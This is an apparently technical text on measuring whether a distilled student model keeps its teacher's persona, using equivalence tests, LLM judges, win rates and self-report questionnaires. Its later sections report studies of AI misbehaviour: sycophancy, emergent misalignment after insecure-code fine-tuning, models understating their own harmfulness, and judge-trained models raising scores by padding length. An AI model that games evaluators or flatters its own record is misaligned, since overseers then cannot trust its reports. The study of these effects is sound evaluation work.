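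Suppose Juno's developer sets a margin of five points for jokes on ordinary requests, and the measured rates are 60% for the teacher and 61% for the student. With 1,700 replies from each model, the 90% interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the student passes. With 500 replies from each, it runs from −4.1 to 6.1, so the developer can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. A student can't pass with 500 replies even if its measured rate equals the teacher's, because the interval extends 5.1 points either way.

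Two models can also be detectably different and still equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's scores in the two languages using an equivalence margin of ten points. Four of the 12 models showed statistically significant differences, none larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

The verdict also depends on the size of the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a margin of five points in advance and reported results for three and seven as well, which lets readers apply a stricter or looser standard. Setting a margin in advance should be more common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

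### How many replies an equivalence test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of test items when both models answer the same questions:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of items that are flips, and the formula assumes that the true difference in accuracy is zero. On the MMLU benchmark, compressed models typically disagree with the original on 14% of items, so a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would require 7,727 questions for the two-point margin, because this approach ignores how often the models succeed and fail on the same items.

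These figures give only about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh presents. With no true difference, each one-sided test fails 20% of the time, and the two never fail together, so 40% of evaluations fail one of them. An 80% chance of passing both tests requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the required number of questions by about 39%, to roughly 3,000 in the MMLU example.

Using the same messages for both models may not help when testing Juno's jokes. If each reply to an ordinary request independently has a 60% chance of containing a joke, the two models' labels disagree 48% of the time, as they would for unrelated messages. With the corrected formula and a five-point margin, the developer needs about 1,650 replies from each model.

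Passing an equivalence test shows equivalence only on the quantity measured. With enough replies, Student C will usually pass a test of its overall joke rate with a five-point margin. Similarly, of Singh's 145 comparisons in which a compressed model exactly matched the original's accuracy, 128 still contained flips. The developer should therefore run a separate test for each kind of message.

In replies to distressed users, only an increase in jokes matters, so a one-sided test is enough. To show with 95% confidence that the student's joke rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 replies with no jokes. The classifier described earlier would wrongly flag about 15 of these, so a person has to read every flagged reply. Someone should also check a sample of the rest, since the classifier misses some jokes.

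A margin for MMD is harder to choose because nobody knows from experience what a distance of 0.01 means to users. One reasonable approach is to reword the persona prompt without changing its meaning and measure the MMD between the teacher's responses under the two wordings. If the operator would accept either wording, a student whose MMD from the teacher is reliably smaller than this is probably close enough.

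### Lost variety

A student can match every trait rate and still repeat itself more than the teacher. In the earlier example about the boiling point of water, the teacher has five equally likely replies, and the student gives only two of them, with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

A kernel that equals 1 only when two replies are identical detects the problem. Two teacher replies match with probability 0.20, two student replies with probability 0.52, and a teacher reply and a student reply with probability 0.20. The MMD is therefore 0.20 + 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.32. The total shows that the models differ, and the first two terms show that the student repeats itself more than twice as often as the teacher. Long replies are rarely identical, so evaluators need a kernel that also gives intermediate values to replies with similar wording or meaning.

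Gao and colleagues give an example from one of the services that failed their test. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, the original Llama-3 8B gave varied details, including two different publishers and dates. All three sample replies from the service named the same publisher and year, which suggests that the service's distribution was narrower.

Distillation itself may cause this narrowing. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained ten small DistilGPT2 students to answer biomedical questions, using one sampled reply from a GPT-2 teacher for each question. The students' replies varied noticeably less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei explain that a single sample shows the student only one of the many answers the teacher might have given.

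The correlation between the teacher's and student's variability ($R^2$) rose from 0.071 with one reply per question to 0.138 with five. But in another experiment, where 20 students learned from identical teacher replies, the students varied slightly more than their teacher, by an amount Cui and Pei consider negligible. These models are also tiny by current standards, so a developer should measure a modern student's variety rather than assume it has shrunk.

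The evaluator has to draw several replies to the same message from each model, because one reply per message can't show whether the student would give the same answer again. The evaluator should also compare replies to different messages, which the kernel test of Gao and colleagues doesn't do. A student that ends every conversation with the same joke about coffee might look normal on each message, but anyone who uses it daily will notice the repetition.

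## LLM-judge ratings and pairwise win rates

An LLM judge is a language model that reads finished replies and either scores them or chooses between them. It needs no labeled examples or access to the models' probabilities, and it can assess qualities that are hard to count. For example, "Nicely done" is friendly to a user who has passed an exam but cruel to one who has just lost a job. A joke classifier may miss the difference, and two badly chosen words in a long reply barely raise the mean KL divergence, but a competent judge will usually flag them. However, developers mostly ask judges whether replies are good, and a student can write good replies that are very different from the teacher's.

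### Ratings and rubrics

A rating needs a rubric, which lists the qualities to score and explains the scale. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), for example, DeepSeek V3 rated rewritten lines of dialogue from 1 to 5 on three qualities: whether they kept the original meaning, fit the conversation, and matched the character's way of speaking. The paper used an LLM judge because automatic metrics are poor at detecting whether a line makes sense in context.

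The meaning of the score depends on the judge's input. A judge given only the user's message and the reply rates general quality. If a user asks Student B for its name and B answers "I'm an AI assistant", this judge has no basis for deducting points.

A judge that also reads the persona prompt can notice the missing name, but it rates how well a reply follows the prompt, and the teacher itself doesn't always joke. Suppose the judge gives 5 to a reply with a dry joke and 3 to a plain one. On ordinary requests, the teacher and Student A both average 4.2, and Student D averages 4.8. A developer who picks the highest score will choose D, although A's score matches the teacher's.

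An LLM judge can rate how closely a student's reply resembles the teacher's reply to the same message. However, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges' scores become unreliable when the reference answer conflicts with what the judge model learned in training. The judge may therefore give a student a lower score for faithfully copying the teacher's mistakes.

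Developers then average the scores over messages, and often over the qualities in the rubric too. A mean of 4 can come from replies that all score 4 or from an even mix of 3s and 5s. Averaging can also hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose a judge gives 5 to a plain reply to a distressed user and 1 to a joke. The teacher averages 5 on messages from distressed users and Student C averages 2.6. If those messages make up 1% of traffic, they lower C's overall mean by only 0.024 points relative to the teacher's.

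A teacher and student can get identical scores on every message and still reply differently, since a pun and a deadpan remark can both earn a 5. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) describes models that copied template-like replies from their training examples. The replies suited the character, so a judge reading them one at a time could fairly rate them highly for personality. To detect the repetition, the judge also read 20 messages and replies together and rated their variety from 1 to 7. An evaluator could have a judge rate 20 teacher replies and 20 student replies in the same way.

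### Agreement with human raters

Some recent LLM judges agree with people on role-play almost as well as people agree with one another. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for 200 role-play queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.88. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority of three annotators in 90% to 100% of comparisons between models, depending on the aspect of character being judged. However, those comparisons paired models as different as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o, and a student should be much closer to its teacher.

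Other results are weaker, particularly on style. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared several judges with human annotations of 50 dialogue samples. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge, had correlations above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but only 0.35 for style. Judges also disagree with one another. Three of them rated role-play in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. (Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

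LLM judges can also apply a persona description more literally than people do. Law students and an LLM judge rated characters in simulated court cases for *LegalWorld* (2026). The LLM's score was within one point of the human score 92.8% of the time for lawyers but only 56.7% for clients, because people accepted clients who knew some law and the LLM treated this as out of character. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), GPT-4, an older judge, classed about 70% of a simulated client's replies as coherent, while each of three human raters accepted at least 88%.

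The usual measures of agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *Persistent Personas?*, a judge and a human annotator were within one point of each other on 94% of one set of five-point ratings, but gave the same score on only 64%. If two raters use only 4s and 5s, they will always be within one point, even if their scores are unrelated.

A correlation computed across very different models can also overstate how well a judge agrees with people. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, asked two LLM judges and a panel of experienced advice-givers to rate replies to people with personal problems. The judges' scores correlated with the panel's average ratings at 0.29 to 0.63 across replies from six sources, but at 0.17 to 0.39 among replies from a single source. Telling a good student from its teacher is more like rating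 replies from a single source.

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an even more basic skill, identifying who is speaking. A judge read a line from a known character and a line from an unknown one, then chose the unknown speaker from four or five candidates with written profiles. The lines came from novels, screenplays and educational videos. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the test kept only items where another language model had assigned the correct answer at most 50% confidence. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

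People also disagree about personas, which limits how much agreement we can expect from a judge. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* had five annotators rate how naturally a character spoke (that is, without forced catchphrases) and measured a reliability of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. *ANIMASK* (2026) uses the sensible rule that a judge passes if it agrees with the human majority at least as well as the humans agree with one another. Juno's developer could apply this rule to teacher and student replies, with a separate check for messages from distressed users.

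### Errors in scores

An LLM judge's scores often bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each reply ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from that reply's most common score. Because most replies received similar high scores, these small changes could easily reverse a comparison. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the two replies in each pair separately on a five-point scale, it gave the reply that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and many of the rest were ties.

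Judges also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared LLM and human scores for 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below. This has little effect on a comparison if the same judge scores both models. Compression, where judges narrow the gap between weak and strong work, is a bigger problem. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below, which shrank the gap by 278 points. Of four other sets of scores, two showed clear compression, one showed none, and one showed the reverse.

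A judge can also report larger differences than a person does. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) had a judge and one person rate the readability of 20 pairs of computer programs. Their rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.77, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the person's. One human rater is too few to show which was right. The discrepancy would still matter in an equivalence test, which depends on the size of the gap. If the developer allows a gap of 0.2 points, some students would pass with a judge that shrinks differences but fail with one that magnifies them.

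Even the numerical range of the rating scale affects the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had judges use several ranges and converted the scores to a common scale. Switching from a five-point scale to a 0-to-10 scale moved some scores by more than 10% of the range. The share of scores that moved this much varied from under 1% to about 30%, depending on the judge and the task. An evaluator should therefore use one judge and one rubric throughout, and report the gap between the teacher and the unprompted base on the same scale so that readers can judge how large a difference of 0.2 points is.

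Length also affects scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that judges systematically prefer longer replies, even if the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. Jokes make replies longer, so Student D may score higher for both its humor and its length. A developer can check for a length effect by comparing the models only on pairs of replies of similar length.

Many judges favor their own writing. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and found biases from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. A judge may also rate its own answer highly because the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separated bias from quality by comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted ones, and found less self-preference in larger models.

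Self-preference is probably a smaller problem when the teacher and student are the same underlying model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) argues this about its own tests, in which GPT-5.1 judged pairs of replies that GPT-5.1 had written. But a student that has lost some of its persona will write more like an ordinary assistant, and a judge might prefer it for that reason, since *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor text they find predictable. Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because many assistants share a similar default style.

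### From verdicts to a win rate

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies to the same message and chooses one, without using a rating scale. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable than scores. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers.

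With $n$ comparisons, the usual formula for the student's win rate is

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}$$

A common error is position bias, a preference for whichever reply comes first or last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it as high as 10 to 15 percentage points. The standard remedy is to show the judge each pair twice, once in each order, but evaluators differ in how they treat inconsistent verdicts. For example, out of 100 pairs, a judge might pick the student in both orders for 28, pick the teacher in both orders for 12, and change its choice with the order for the other 60.

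- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends counting inconsistent verdicts as ties, which gives the student (28 + 30)/100 = 58%.
- Maiya and colleagues discarded such verdicts when they measured coherence, which would give 28/40 = 70%.
- Counting only consistent wins, out of all the pairs, gives 28%.

A win rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which rule produced it and how many verdicts were inconsistent.

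The evaluator can also estimate the position bias instead of canceling it. *DIAL* (2026) describes statistical models of paired comparisons that treat display order as a separate factor. For two models, the simplest version is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + \beta z$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the judge picks the student, and $z$ is +1 if the student's reply comes first and −1 if it comes second. If the student wins 64% of the time in first place and 44% in second, then $\theta$ is 0.17 and $\beta$ is 0.41. Setting $z$ to zero removes position bias and gives a win rate of 54%. The simple average of 64% and 44% is also 54%, but the model still works if one order occurs more often than the other.

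The judge's prompt shouldn't identify which model wrote each reply. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows that labeling a reply as the judge's own or another model's can shift the verdict in either direction.

### Why 50% is not equivalence

If two models behave identically, each should win half the time. But an even win rate doesn't show that they behave identically, because the student's wins on some messages can cancel its losses on others.

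A student can win exactly 50% of comparisons with its teacher even if it never writes the plain replies that make up 40% of the teacher's output. For example, a student might joke in every reply to an ordinary request, while its teacher jokes in only 60%. Half the requests are casual, and for these the judge always picks a joking reply over a plain one. The other half concern work, and for these it always picks the plain reply. If both replies joke, it chooses at random. On casual requests, the student wins the 40% of comparisons in which the teacher's reply is plain and half of the other 60%, for a win rate of 70%. On work requests, it wins only half of that 60%, or 30%, so its overall win rate is 50%.

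As with trait rates, the solution is to calculate a separate win rate for each kind of message. In this example, the rates for casual and work requests would show the difference after a few dozen comparisons.

An overall rate close to 50% also needs enough data to support it. For the equivalence test described earlier, with a margin of five points and a true win rate of 50%, an 80% chance of passing requires

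$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282) \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 860$$

The comparisons have to be independent. Ten pairs of replies to each of 86 messages give 860 comparisons, but these carry less information than 860 independent ones because the judge will tend to favor the same model each time on a given message.

Ties reduce the number of comparisons required, because each tie contributes exactly one half. If half the comparisons are ties, about 430 comparisons are enough. However, a bad judge can also produce ties. If a judge always picks the first reply, its choice changes whenever the order does, so every comparison is a tie, the win rate is exactly 50%, and any student passes. The evaluator should therefore first confirm that the judge can distinguish the teacher from a model known to be different, such as the unprompted base.

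A student can pass an equivalence test on one question and fail it on another. Kumar and colleagues asked 159 people to rank advice from four models, including the original assistant and a version trained to vary its approach with the situation. When the question was which advice the person would want now, people ranked the trained version above the original 49.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 45.8% to 53.3%). This interval lies within five points of 50%, so the result would have met a five-point margin fixed in advance. When the question was which advice would help more in the longer term, the rate for the same replies was 56.3% (52.4% to 60.1%), with an interval that excludes 50%. Kumar and colleagues rightly say that the near-parity on immediate preference does not establish equivalence.

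### How the question decides the winner

When asked which reply is better, a judge rates quality according to its own preferences. Asking which reply fits the persona better rewards exaggeration, though it seems closer to measuring fidelity. The win rates below follow from simple assumptions about two judges.

Both judges compare each student's replies with the teacher's on Juno's normal traffic. The persona judge is given Juno's prompt. It prefers replies with a joke on ordinary requests, replies with the name on identity questions, and replies without a joke to distressed users. The quality judge marks down jokes as distracting in ordinary replies and offensive in replies to distressed users, and the name doesn't affect its choice. Each judge chooses at random when neither reply has an advantage.

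| Student | "Which fits the persona better?" | "Which is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 48% | 50% |
| C | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| D | 64% | 36% |

The persona judge ranks Student D first, well above the teacher, because D jokes when the teacher would have been plain. The quality judge ranks D last. Student C wins only 20% of comparisons on messages from distressed users, but these messages are too rare for either judge's overall win rate to reveal the problem. Student A scores 50% on both questions, but B and C score so close to A that hundreds of comparisons wouldn't reliably separate them from it.

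People can object to exaggeration if the rubric instructs them to, as the question about forced catchphrases did. A rubric for Juno might include a question about whether a reply has more humor than the persona calls for. But the instruction "use dry humor" doesn't specify how much, and only the teacher's replies show the right amount, which is a joke in about 60% of them.

### Matching replies to a reference

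An evaluator can measure fidelity directly by asking which of two replies came from the same model as a reference reply. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) used this design to test models that imitate individual people online. Each of 360 participants read a user's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one from the user and one from a model, and chose the one they thought the user had written.

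For Juno, the earlier messages would be a set of teacher replies. The two candidates would be a new teacher reply and a student reply to the same message. If the judge picks the teacher's reply 50% of the time, it can't tell the models apart. A rate well below 50% is also evidence of a difference, because the judge finds the student's replies more typical of Juno than the teacher's.

Showing the judge only one reference reply can give a misleading result. Suppose the judge picks the candidate that matches the reference on whether it contains a joke, and chooses at random if both match or neither does. Against Student D on ordinary requests, this judge picks the real teacher's reply only 47% of the time. Paired agreement between trait labels has the same problem, and it also scored D too high because D jokes often.

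The evaluator can avoid it by giving the judge many reference replies and having it compare sets of candidates. Suppose there are enough references to establish that the teacher jokes about 60% of the time, and the judge compares ten replies from the teacher with ten from D. If it picks the set with a joke count closer to six, it will identify the teacher's set correctly about 89% of the time. A judge might not count jokes this accurately, and Zhou and colleagues' results on identifying speakers are a reason to test it first on the teacher and the base.

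Judges can also rate how a reply differs from the reference. Kumar and colleagues had judges compare a reply with a human one on two scales from −2 to +2, where 0 meant a match. One scale measured whether the reply was harsher or warmer, and the other whether it did more or less to help the person face the situation and make their own choice. On 300 situations with six candidate replies each, two judges' preferences among the candidates correlated at 0.71 with this method, but at 0.36 when the judges scored every reply separately and the researchers computed the differences. Kumar and colleagues estimate that separate scoring would need about seven judge calls per reply to reach a reliability of 0.8, compared with 1.6 for direct comparison.

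A scale with zero in the middle also helps with personas because it shows too much humor as clearly as too little. Juno's developer should average the signed differences over several replies to each kind of message before taking the absolute value. Averaging first cancels out random variation in the teacher's jokes but preserves D's steady excess.

### A closer match that people liked less

Kumar and colleagues also give a clear example of a distributional metric conflicting with human preferences. They wanted an assistant to vary its advice as people do, and they classified replies as supportive, constructively challenging, practical, placating or cynical. Replies from the original model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, were mostly supportive, while human replies from advice websites were far more varied.

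One of their training methods was inverse-process distillation. GPT-5.4 read each problem and the human reply to it, then reconstructed reasoning that could have led to the reply. The student learned to write this reasoning followed by the human reply, and at inference it received only the problem. The teacher in this setup is the group of people who wrote the replies.

To measure the match, Kumar and colleagues had an LLM judge assign an approach to every reply to 1,652 test problems. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's mix of approaches $p$ and the human mix $q$:

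$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Inverse-process distillation reduced it under all three judges, but by very different amounts.

| Judge | Original model | After inverse-process distillation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
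| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.106 | 0.040 | 62% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.133 | 0.083 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.139 | 0.080 | 42% |

In a blinded study, 178 people with experience giving advice ranked replies from the original model, three models trained on human replies, and two prompted versions of the original. They ranked each trained model above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person receiving the reply would want now and for what would help that person in the longer term. On seven-point scales, the model trained by inverse-process distillation scored 1.88 points lower than the original for suitable tone and 1.06 points higher for potential harm.

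This is partly because the divergence compares only the overall mix of replies. A model can challenge the right share of people but choose the wrong ones, or challenge them badly. GPT-5.4-nano classed the human reply as constructively challenging for 199 problems, and it classed 57% of the distilled model's replies to those problems as cynical. Agreement with the human approach on individual problems improved, but only from a kappa of 0.08 to 0.22.

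However, the low rankings don't prove that the model copied people badly. The same judge classed 26% of the human replies as cynical, so a perfect copy would often have been cynical too. Participants didn't rank the human replies, which would have shown whether they disliked those as well or only the model's imitation of them. A study of a distilled persona should therefore have people rank the teacher's replies along with the student's.

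*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* trained models to earn high scores from a judge. The scores rose, partly because the replies were longer, but the models got worse at predicting what people had actually said. A developer who uses a judge to train a student or choose among its checkpoints therefore needs a different judge to evaluate it. Kumar and colleagues measured how much of a gain remains when the judge changes. They used Gemma to pick the best of 64 replies to each problem. The improvement in quality by Qwen's ratings was only 56% of the improvement by Gemma's. For closeness to the human approach, it was 28%.

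A second judge won't catch errors that both judges share. Gemma and Qwen both predicted less potential harm from the version of the assistant that reached near-parity in the study of 159 people than from the original, with an average difference of 0.36 points. Human raters instead rated that version's potential harm 0.21 points higher than the original's. Juno's developer should therefore have people read the replies to distressed users, however well the student scores with LLM judges.

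## Persona questionnaires and self-description

An evaluator can also ask the teacher and student the same questions about themselves, such as how often they joke or what their name is, and compare the answers. This takes few resources and often requires no judge. However, it measures how the models describe themselves, and a language model's description of its own behavior can be quite wrong.

### Four kinds of questionnaire

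The best-known questionnaire is the personality inventory, a list of statements that the model rates, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Big Five Inventory, which psychologists wrote for people, has 44 statements about five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A trait's score is the average rating of its statements, after reversing the ratings of those that describe the opposite trait. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about habits of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers.

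In a forced choice, the model picks from a few fixed answers. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) describes everyday situations and offers several responses to each, because rating a statement also requires the model to convert an attitude into a number. Some forced choices are indirect. In one format from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each linked to a trait such as good or evil.

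In an interview, the model gives open-ended answers and a judge scores them. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) shows why one score per answer can mislead. When GPT-4o had a persona that was neither introverted nor extroverted, two of its answers were neutral on average, but only one was neutral throughout. The other mixed introverted and extroverted statements.

Finally, an evaluator can ask about identity directly, as Lazaridis and colleagues did to check whether their student called itself EdgeRunner AI. They scored only the name, but a fuller test would also cover the other facts in the persona prompt.

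### From answers to a comparison

The simplest comparison is item agreement, the share of questions on which the teacher and student give the same answer. It needs the unprompted base model as a control, because most statements in a general inventory have nothing to do with dry humor. If the base model already agrees with Juno's teacher on 36 of 44 items, a student that agrees on 38 has learned very little.

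Profile distance compares trait scores instead of single answers. For $K$ traits, with student scores $s_k$ and teacher scores $t_k$, one version is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{s_k - t_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of trait $k$ across a reference group, such as the same model under many personas. Dividing by it keeps traits that vary widely from dominating the result. *Measure what Matters* (2025) uses this kind of scaling to compare persona-prompted models with their base on a personality inventory and a set of scenarios.

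Measuring the distance between the teacher's and student's trait scores penalizes a student for exaggerating the persona, which the student's raw score alone does not. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) gave two personality inventories to prompted and trained versions of Llama 3 and found that training produced the intended traits more effectively than prompting. If the trained models had been students of the prompted ones, their stronger scores would have counted as errors.

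To measure test-retest noise, the evaluator gives the teacher the questionnaire twice, in fresh conversations, and correlates the two sets of answers. Contreras gave every item to 25 models 30 times each, and scores correlated across runs at 0.965 or higher. With stability that high, noise is unlikely to explain a correlation of only 0.80 between a student's answers and the teacher's. An evaluator with access to the model's answer probabilities can avoid most of the repetition. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, the average of the sampled ratings correlated at 0.999 with the expected rating calculated from the probabilities.

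Answers can be stable in one format and change in another. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that the same model's personality scores differed greatly across three equivalent wordings, and also when the order of the options was reversed. Contreras found that rated statements and scenario questions about the same tendencies ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. Juno's developer should therefore use at least two formats and report the distance for each.

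### Reading a description and learning one

When Juno's teacher rates the statement "I often use dry humor", it can agree by reading the instruction to use dry humor in its prompt. The student has no such instruction and learned from Juno's replies. Unless some of those replies described Juno, the student has to generalize from using dry humor to describing itself as using it.

If a humorous teacher and its student answer a persona questionnaire differently, the student may have lost the humor, or it may be humorous but never have learned to describe itself that way. Matching answers are also ambiguous, because a student can learn the description without the behavior.

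The training data affects which mistake is more likely. The second training stage used by Maiya and colleagues trains self-description directly. One of its ten prompts is a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography covering the model's character, beliefs and values. In reply, the nonchalant Llama claimed that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles. A student trained on thousands of such texts should do well on a questionnaire regardless of how it treats users, while a student trained only on answers to practical requests has had no practice describing itself.

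A student may be able to describe its own behavior without practice in doing so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models could state behaviors they had learned only from examples, and finds that a very small adjustment to the weights is enough to produce this ability. An evaluator still can't assume that a particular student has it.

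The evaluator can resolve this ambiguity by measuring behavior as well. *Stable Personas* (2026) pairs self-reports with observers' ratings because neither alone can reveal a gap between the two. For Juno, the evaluator would collect self-ratings from the teacher and the student, along with observers' ratings of each model's replies on the same traits. If the self-ratings differ but the observers' ratings match, the student has kept the teacher's behavior on those traits and lost only the self-description.

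### How well self-reports predict behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested whether persona prompts that change a model's self-reports also change its behavior. The study used 12 models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o, and two personas, each written in three styles from earlier research.

The first persona was agreeable, and its behavioral test measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the score recorded whether it changed its answer. The second persona had strong self-control. Its test was a card game in which the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. All the models also completed the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation.

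Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to see how well each score revealed whether the persona was present.

| Persona | Coefficient for the self-reported trait | Coefficient for behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

With a coefficient of 4, raising the score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona is present by about 55, compared with only 1.1 for a coefficient of 0.1. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the self-report regressions included six traits together while the behavioral regressions each used a single score, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

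Han and colleagues show only that a trait score is poor evidence about behavior the persona prompt doesn't specify. Persona prompts do change the behavior they specify, such as the joking of Juno's teacher. The expectation that agreeable models would be sycophantic comes from studies of people, and a model can be agreeable without giving up its moral judgments. Trait scores were also poor evidence about behavior without the special personas. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%.

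Broad traits only weakly predict specific acts in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes toward the specific task they were about to do. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these self-reports correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across three tasks, about as well as in people. The correlation for the best Big Five traits was only 0.07.

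Much of this link depended on the shared conversation. When the questions and task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The models' sycophancy itself also changed, which suggests that answering the questions had influenced it. Giving the models 30 different personas usually made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it didn't restore the link to behavior in any model that had lost it. Juno's developer should keep the questionnaire and the behavioral test in separate conversations, because a student that has just agreed that it never jokes with upset users may then joke less with the next upset user.

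Self-reports also match behavior poorly when the questions are written specifically for language models. Contreras collected 2,500 replies from the 25 models and had people rate 300 of them on the traits in the questionnaire. Self-reports correlated with these ratings at 0.09 on average and at most 0.40, for verbosity, even though the people's ratings correlated with those of LLM judges at 0.51 on average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was slightly below the model average for guardedness, but people's ratings placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

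These comparisons are between models, but questionnaire answers can also fail to match behavior within a single model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of individual statements with their behavior in scenarios based on those statements. For several traits, higher ratings generally went with less of the behavior. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), personas from different demographic groups changed questionnaire answers in the expected directions, but the probabilities the models gave to generated text showed no such pattern.

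A self-description can also be accurate only because it would fit any assistant. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. The models were also biased in their own favor, putting their own rate about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's where a high rate would be harmful.

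Self-reports can track changes in behavior when those changes are large. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful, then retrained them on correct examples. Across 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, although the training data contained no descriptions of the models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's self-description without targeting it.

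But the retraining seems to have improved the models' self-descriptions more than their behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, still far above the original models' 0.07. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the problem was mostly fixed. The two scales aren't equivalent, however, because measured harmfulness used the worst of ten replies to each prompt.

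### Personascope: one introduction, four kinds of conduct

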